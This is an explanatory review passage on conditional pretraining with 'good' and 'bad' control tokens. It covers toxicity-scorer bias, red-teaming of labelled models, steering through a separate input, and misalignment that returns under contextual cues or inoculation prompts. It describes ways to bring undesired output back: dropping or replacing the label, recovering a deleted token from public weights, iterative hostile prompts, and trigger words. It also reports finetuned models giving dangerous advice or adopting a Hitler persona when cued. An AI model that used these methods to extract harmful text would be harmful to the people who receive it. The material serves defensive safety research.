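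The published examples include a description of a beer, a lesson for double bass players and praise for a lemony drink, with scores from 0.89 to 0.95. Five of the seven contain a word such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", which begins with the letters of an ethnic slur, so Perspective may have been reacting to pieces of words.

The correlation between human ratings and Perspective's scores was 0.49 for the standard model, 0.30 after the strictest training-data filter and 0.17 when the researchers also screened the output. Adding PPLM brought the correlation back to 0.49, so stronger detoxification didn't always make the scores less reliable. The raters also disagreed with each other, scoring 0.49 for agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They found it hard to decide whether a neutral report about war or an insult aimed at Nazis should count as toxic.

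None of these models used conditional training, but the same question applies to a low score from a conditional model. A drop from a high score to a moderate one probably means readers would notice less toxicity. Once scores are close to zero, a further drop may mean only that the model has learned to avoid harmless words that trigger the scorer. Welbl and colleagues doubted that lowering the scores further would make text less toxic to human readers.

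### Dialects and mentions of minorities

False alarms affect some groups more than others. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators were significantly less likely to call the same tweets offensive when told which dialect the tweets were in, so at least part of the bias came from the annotators' judgements. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found bias against African American English in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

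Labels also vary with annotators' beliefs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a later study by Sap and colleagues, in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Such annotators add both kinds of error, flagging harmless text and missing abuse.

In Welbl's sample, Perspective scored 27.9% of tweets in African American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans. Some of this gap could reflect real differences between the tweets. With a threshold of 0.5, 72% of the African American English tweets would get the "good" label, compared with 85% of tweets in the other dialect. The ratio of African American English to the other dialect would therefore be about 15% lower in the "good" text than in the original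 sample.

Mentions of minorities have a similar effect. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the text that Welbl's standard model generated and in 4.1% of the text that Perspective scored above 0.5. For the most heavily filtered model, it appeared in 30.2% of the text scored above 0.5. One of the researchers read 50 flagged passages containing the word and judged about a third to be false alarms, a third toxic and a third unclear.

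Detoxify, which labelled Korbak's toxicity data, shares this weakness. Its documentation warns of bias against "already vulnerable minority groups" and says the tool rates swearing as toxic whatever the author's intent. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) tested Perspective, several Detoxify models and three sentiment scorers on online and spoken English. Most were biased against African American English expressions.

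#### What happens to the mislabelled text

If a developer deletes flagged text, the model has less of these dialects and subjects to learn from, which probably explains why Welbl's filters most hurt the model's performance on text by and about these groups. Xu and colleagues reported the same pattern for African American English in 2021, according to Welbl's paper. The dialect was already rare, at 0.07% of the documents in C4.

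A developer who labels the text instead keeps it in the corpus, so the model should still learn to understand the dialect. But it also learns that the dialect often follows the same label as insults. When a user requests "good" text, the model will tend to avoid both. It might change the subject when asked about gay history, or reply in standard English to someone who writes in African American English. A search such as SafeBeam could have a similar effect by discarding continuations that mention a minority.

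Labelling therefore damages the model's knowledge less, but it doesn't prevent bias in what the model writes. It may make the bias easier to repair, because the model already knows the dialect and a developer could finetune it on harmless examples under the "good" label. None of these studies of bias tested a model trained with labels, so these claims are predictions.

Measuring the damage takes some care. A model's loss can hide a strong bias. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a system that screens whole documents and accepts each with a probability of at least ε. Screening can raise the loss per token by no more than

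−(1/n) × ln ε

where n is the length of the document in tokens. Suppose the system rejects nearly everything about female actors and accepts such a document only once in 100 million attempts. For a document of 500 tokens, the loss rises by at most 0.04 per token, although the system almost never produces the text. Developers should therefore also check how often a model writes about each group when asked for "good" text.

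### Perspective's scores have changed over time

The same sentence can also get a different label depending on when a developer scores it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts test with Perspective in February 2023, more than two years after it was first scored. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper says 49%). The number of full sentences scoring 0.75 or more fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

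The changes also affected comparisons between models. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of 37 models from HELM, a public benchmark, 24 of them changed rank on the main toxicity measure. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd although its text was the same. The expected maximum toxicity of a recently published detoxification method fell from 33.2% to 23.6% in a few months, also with no change to the text.

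If a classifier is updated while a developer is scoring a corpus for conditional training, similar sentences could get different labels. A threshold of 0.5 would set a different standard before and after the update, and the model would learn from both sets of labels. A developer can avoid the problem by scoring everything with one fixed version of the classifier. This is possible with Detoxify but not with Perspective, which doesn't let users choose a version. Anyone comparing models should also rescore all their output at the same time.

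Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access to Perspective after February and will close it at the end of 2026. Researchers will then be unable to score new text with it, but they can still compare a new scorer with Perspective on the 5.9 million pieces of text, from 77 public datasets, for which Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores.

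## Does the behaviour return when the label is missing or someone works against it?

Conditional training teaches a model to write undesired text and to associate that text with a label. The main objection is that the model can still produce such text, so its behaviour depends on the right label being present and having more influence than the rest of the prompt. Korbak and colleagues concede that a highly capable conditional model could still imitate harmful characters, but they hope developers can find prompts that make it imitate only well-behaved ones.

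### Leaving out "good" or requesting "bad"

Without a label, an ideal conditional model produces text in the same mix as its training data. In Korbak's toxicity experiment, a model that writes its own first label would choose "bad" about 95% of the time. If the program blocks both control tokens, the model relies on what it learned from the 1% of training sentences without labels, which were a random sample. Either way, its output should be about as toxic as a standard model's. The researchers didn't test this, because they supplied "good" whenever they measured toxicity. NVIDIA's larger models lost most of their improvement when the label was missing.

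Someone might also request "bad" text on purpose. How much that helps them depends on the threshold. The standard model's average toxicity score was 0.0141 and the conditional model's was 0.0011 under "good", a label that covered 5% of sentences. If the standard model reproduces the corpus mixture, then

0.0141 = 0.05 × 0.0011 + 0.95 × (score under "bad")

and the score under "bad" is about 0.0148, only 5% above the standard model's. In the online discussion, Korbak and colleagues reported that text written under "bad" tended to be toxic, which suggests a larger effect than this estimate, but they gave no figures. They also hadn't compared the model's abilities under the two labels.

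A more precise "bad" label is more useful to someone who wants toxic text. NVIDIA reserved its toxic label for samples that Perspective scored 0.5 or more, about 4% of the corpus. A model that had learned this label perfectly would write such text every time it was given the label, about 24 times as often as a standard model.

### Can a developer block the "bad" token?

A company that runs the model on its own computers can prevent both problems. Its program can put "good" in front of every request, give "bad" a probability of zero, and avoid converting anything a user types into a control token. The last step wouldn't work for NVIDIA's labels because they were ordinary words, so a user could type the toxic one.

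Participants in the online discussion also considered what to do before publishing a model. One suggested deleting the "bad" token from the vocabulary and the model's parameters, so that anyone who wanted to use it would have to rediscover it. Another proposed blocking the corresponding direction in the network's activations. A more drastic idea was to corrupt the sentences labelled "bad", but participants expected this to harm "good" text too, because the model learns from both.

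These protections are weak once the weights are public. Anyone can then write their own generation program without the block. Deleting the token removes only a short list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2), and the rest of the network would still respond to those numbers as before. An attacker could search for a replacement by adjusting a new list of numbers until the model predicts a sample of toxic text well.

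The attacker may not even need to search, because leaving out the "good" label should make the model write like its whole training corpus, including the undesired text. Further finetuning can also change the model's default behaviour. In *Safety Pretraining*, even finetuning on school mathematics made models comply with more harmful requests. Labels therefore help people who want clean output from a model with public weights, but they do little to stop someone from getting undesired output on purpose.

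### Ten rounds of hostile prompts

A user who can't change the label can still write a prompt that makes undesired text likely. Korbak and colleagues tested this by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. They used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows instructions, to write the prompts. They gave it only an instruction and examples of earlier prompts, not the target model's answers or weights.

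Each test began with a pool of prompts. For toxicity, they came from the challenging part of RealToxicityPrompts, and for private data and code style, the researchers wrote them by hand. The target model answered each prompt 512 times, and the average misalignment score of the answers became the prompt's score, u. The program then picked four prompts from the pool, with probabilities proportional to

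exp(u/β)

where a smaller β favours the most successful prompts more strongly. For toxicity, β was 0.1, so a prompt with a score of 0.5 was about 55 times as likely to be picked as one with a score of 0.1. InstructGPT saw the four examples and wrote 20 new prompts intended to cause the same failure, which the program added to the pool. The researchers ran ten rounds of this process and repeated the whole procedure ten times for each model and task.

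Conditional training and filtering were the most robust methods overall. On toxicity and private data, the conditional model's average score after ten rounds was as low as a tenth of the standard model's, and much lower than the standard model's score after a single round.

Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity, and the result held on a fixed set of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. This may be because the method penalises toxic continuations wherever they occur, including after toxic openings, so it doesn't rely on a label that a prompt could outweigh. The model also lost some general ability, which may explain part of its resistance. On private data, unlikelihood training was the least robust of the methods that used scores, and the only one that wasn't significantly more robust than standard pretraining.

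For every method, scores kept rising each round and had not clearly levelled off by the tenth. Ten rounds add only about 200 prompts to the pool, and a determined attacker could try far more. The main measure also averages over all prompts in the pool, whereas an attacker needs only one that works. The code results are harder to interpret because the researchers scored each prompt together with its answer, so untidy code in InstructGPT's prompts counted against the target model.

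In these tests, the program always put "good" first and never let the model write "bad". The results therefore show how well a correct label works against a hostile prompt, but not what happens when the label is missing or false.

Korbak and colleagues also attacked models trained with labels only late in training. Models with labels throughout were always more robust than those with labels for the last 10% of training, and usually more robust than those with labels for the last half. On private data, the fully labelled model's score took ten rounds of attack to reach the level that a finetuned model's score reached after one. As in the tests without hostile prompts, part of this advantage may come from training on more labels rather than from training on them earlier.

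### Why context can outweigh a label

A language model has to work out what kind of text it is continuing. Castillo and colleagues express this with a simplified model of a corpus that mixes several kinds of text, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. If f is the kind of text, the probability of the next token is

p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) × p(f | context)

The second factor is the model's estimate, from the context, of the kind of text f. Whoever writes the context controls this estimate, so a few sentences in the style of Reddit can make the model continue the text as if it came from Reddit. If a developer supplies f as an input, the second factor drops out and the prediction becomes p(next token | context, f).

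Korbak's "good" token should have the same effect, but a label in the text is only evidence about what follows. In the earlier invented example with an imperfect scorer, 4% of all sentences were toxic, as were 0.44% of those labelled "good". A model trained on these labels learns that "good" is occasionally wrong, and a hostile prompt suggests that this is one of those occasions. The table shows the chance of a toxic continuation for prompts that are more or less typical of toxic text, assuming the prompt is equally strong evidence with and without the label:

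| How much likelier the prompt is before toxic text | Without a label | After "good" |
|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 4% | 0.4% |
| 50 times | 68% | 18% |
| 500 times | 95% | 69% |

The label divides the odds of toxic text by about nine, whatever the prompt. An attacker can cancel this out with a prompt that multiplies those odds by about nine. This would produce the pattern in the red-teaming results, where the conditional model always performed better but its toxicity score kept rising.

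The label's position probably weakens its effect further, because in the red-teaming tests "good" came before the attacker's prompt and the model's own answer had no label.

Better label accuracy would help with the first problem but wouldn't remove the general conflict between what a context makes likely and what the developer wants. Castillo and colleagues call this conflict "context momentum" and cite research that identified it as a major factor in a successful attack on one of Anthropic's Claude models.

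### A separate input for control signals

Castillo and colleagues address this by keeping the control signal out of the text. In their model, an encoder reads a list of features describing the next stretch of text, and a decoder reads the text and predicts the next token. The decoder can use the encoder's output at every step, but the encoder receives nothing from the decoder, so a user's text can't change how the encoder represents the features.

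To obtain the features, the researchers split web documents into 128-token segments and ran each one through Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into more interpretable parts, supplied 65,536 candidate features. The researchers discarded those that were unclear or badly distributed, grouped similar ones and selected 844 groups for their 3-billion-parameter model. For each segment, the encoder's input could mark a feature as present, absent or unspecified, whereas Korbak's labels distinguished only "good" from "bad".

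A model will ignore the encoder if the earlier text already reveals what comes next. Let C be the earlier text, Y the next segment and F its features. The most that the features can improve the model's predictions is

I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about Y. To increase this difference, the researchers spliced segments of documents together so that the earlier text was a less reliable guide. At generation, the model predicts the features of its own next segment, and a developer can mix in the features they want.

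The researchers tested this with AxBench, a benchmark that asks a model to include a given concept in its answers. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept, its fluency and how well it followed the user's instruction. An attacker then added text to the user's request to remove the concept from the answer while keeping the answer usable.

They compared their model with versions of Pythia-2.8B, an open model of similar size, that they had finetuned to follow a steering instruction or a list of features in the prompt. The first column gives results for attacks proposed by a language model, up to eight per concept. The second gives results for an attacker trained with reinforcement learning for 40 steps. The third is for an attacker that used the target model's weights to optimise four artificial tokens, with one result for unrestricted tokens and one for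 mixtures of real tokens.

| Model and steering method | Concept score kept, proposed attacks | Concepts broken, trained attacker | Concept score kept, artificial tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input, features from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% and 91% |
| Separate input, features from a description | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81% and 92% |
| Pythia finetuned on instructions | 85% | 21 of 47 | between 33% and 42% |
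| Pythia finetuned on feature lists | 73% | 11 of 33 | between 33% and 42% |

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, two stronger models that received the concept as an instruction in the prompt, kept only 26% and 19% of their scores under the proposed attacks. Without an attack, the model with the separate input expressed the concepts less strongly than Pythia finetuned on instructions, so its advantage is robustness.

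A closer comparison used a 412-million-parameter version of the separate-input model and a conventional model of nearly the same size, trained with the same data and recipe. After the attacks, the separate-input model had concept scores of 1.25 to 1.50, while the conventional model scored at most 0.83. The main comparisons don't include a model pretrained with the same features written into the text as ordinary tokens, so they can't show how much of the robustness comes from the separate input and how much from learning the features in pretraining.

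None of the main experiments measured toxicity. The attacks were designed to remove a concept the developer wanted, while an attacker who wants toxic text has to add something the developer tried to exclude. The method could in principle be used against toxicity, because the model can learn that a feature should be absent, but the AxBench results don't show how well it would work.

The developer also has to keep control of the separate input. An attack that wrote directly into one of the model's internal inputs removed most of the steering, and attacks on the model's internal activity weakened the steering about as much as they weakened other methods. Someone who has the weights can also request different features. Because the model predicts its own features from the text, an attacker might influence those predictions, although Castillo and colleagues expect this to require access to the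 weights.

The 3-billion-parameter model was slightly less capable than the finetuned Pythia, scoring 35.0% on MMLU compared with 38.6%. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap to their corpus of 54 billion tokens, which they repeated almost ten times to reduce the amount of labelling. Labelling took 5–10% of their compute, but would have taken about half as much compute as pretraining if every training token had been new.

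### Emergent misalignment and contextual cues

Bad behaviour can also return without an attacker. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the cues that brought it back were sometimes quite ordinary. The paper starts from emergent misalignment, in which finetuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. For instance, a model finetuned to write insecure code may also give dangerous medical advice.

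Mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, or training on harmless ones afterwards, makes this effect largely disappear in standard tests. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the tests with prompts that resembled the bad training data. In one experiment, they finetuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it sometimes gave them when a question mentioned fishing, seafood or the maritime industry, at rates of 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions.

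In other experiments, which used insecure code, the cue was usually an instruction to format the answer like code. For models trained on requests for insecure code as teaching material, the cue was a similar classroom setting.

| Model and finetuning | Misaligned answers without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
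| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | close to 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | close to 0% | 7.1% |

The results vary widely. Mixing in harmless data left a serious problem that standard tests would miss. Finetuning on harmless data afterwards removed nearly all of the behaviour, even when the cue was present, though about one answer in 240 was still misaligned. The classroom cue had hardly any effect on GPT-4o (0.3%).

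Dubiński and colleagues suggest that finetuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts, and that the usual remedies mainly correct the general ones. Conditional training deliberately makes a model behave differently depending on the label. Developers can test how the model responds to the "bad" label, but it may also learn that slang, certain topics or a particular page layout often accompany "bad" text, and these could trigger the same behaviour.

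### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a finetuning method that also labels bad examples. The developer adds an instruction that openly requests the undesired behaviour to the training examples, then leaves it out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues (2025) and Wichers and colleagues (2025) introduced the technique independently, in papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*. Anthropic has since used it in training Claude, according to Dubiński and colleagues.

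The instruction is meant to account for the bad behaviour in the training examples. If it already makes the model behave that badly, training has little left to change, and the model's default behaviour should stay much the same. Wichers and colleagues therefore predict that the more strongly an instruction provokes the behaviour before training, the less of it will remain afterwards. This would let a developer compare instructions without training a model with each one.

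In conditional training, the developer requests "good" text. With inoculation prompting, the model is meant to produce good text when given no instruction, so forgetting the label is harmless. Tan and colleagues found that their inoculated models rarely misbehaved by default, but that a system prompt, a general instruction that comes before the conversation, could still bring out the undesired behaviour fairly easily. Prompts similar to the original inoculation prompt worked, and prompts that only mentioned writing code, whether insecure or secure, worked to some degree.

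Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless requests for honesty or truthfulness could revive bad behaviour in models inoculated while learning insecure code. The requests did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. In another experiment, they trained models on 90 examples that gave the assistant Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples. Given a formatting cue from the training data, models without inoculation identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time. Most inoculated models did so 1% of the time or less, but they nearly always did when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt. Some prompts with the opposite meaning also brought the behaviour back.

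Inoculation can thus make the behaviour stronger under its trigger than it would otherwise have been, just as a precise "bad" label produces a higher proportion of bad text than the corpus contains. With a different inoculation prompt, though, only very similar prompts brought the persona back. A small experiment by Joseph Bejjani, which Dubiński and colleagues cite, found that the prompts that best protected a model's default behaviour were also the strongest triggers.

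*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts revived more of the behaviour when they produced internal activity closer to that of the inoculation context. This similarity predicted which prompts would act as triggers better than similarity in wording did. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a possible remedy, in which the developer restores the inoculation prompt and trains the model to give the same clean answers with the prompt as without it. A developer could try the same with a "bad" label after pretraining.

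### From finetuning to pretraining

These finetuning experiments are only indirect evidence about conditional training. They used a few thousand examples to finetune assistants with established habits, while a conditional model learns both kinds of text from the start of training and from billions of labelled tokens. Dubiński and colleagues call their setting a toy one, but they think the results are also relevant to pretraining, where any bad examples are mixed with a lot of harmless text.

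One of their findings suggests that pretraining may be more vulnerable. They used an inoculation prompt while training GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. Restoring the prompt afterwards produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the self-written case, similar or opposite prompts had no effect. In tests on two other models, the problem grew as the training answers became less likely under the model's own predictions. Pretraining text comes entirely from other writers, so conditional training is at a disadvantage if the same pattern holds there.

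O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested the idea that control tokens are safer than inoculation prompts because they have no synonyms. They did this in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and finetuning. They trained a base model with 120 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of ordinary text and 300 million tokens of synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehaved only in a context marked by a new special token. After teaching the model to hold conversations, they finetuned it on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with the special token in the system prompt.

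Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time and misbehaved on other tests 17% of the time. A model with the same finetuning but no midtraining did so 49% and 41% of the time. The researchers then added ordinary words with related meanings to the system prompt, still without the token:

| Word in the system prompt | Risky advice | Other misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
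| "Sandbox" | 38% | 27% |
| "Simulation" | 43% | 33% |
| "Quarantine" | 51% | 37% |

The last word cancelled nearly all of the benefit. None of these words had any effect before the finetuning on risky advice, so the model must have learned the wider association while learning the behaviour. More midtraining data didn't reliably help either. With 1.8 billion tokens of synthetic documents, the rates without a cue rose to 38% and 26%.

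This experiment is closer to conditional pretraining than the others, but it still differs in important ways. O'Brien and colleagues gave their token a meaning in advance and put it in sentences about the assistant's mode. Their cues had the same sentence form, which may have helped revive the behaviour. Korbak's tokens came directly before the text they described, with no such sentence, and the developer supplied "good" instead of leaving the space empty. Related words may therefore have less effect on a conditionally pretrained model.

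Korbak's finished toxicity model is available to download, so other researchers could measure its output with no label, with the "bad" label, and with the "good" label followed by various cues. Those tests could show whether toxic text returns, but the model is too small for testing the more complex misbehaviour found in finetuned assistants.
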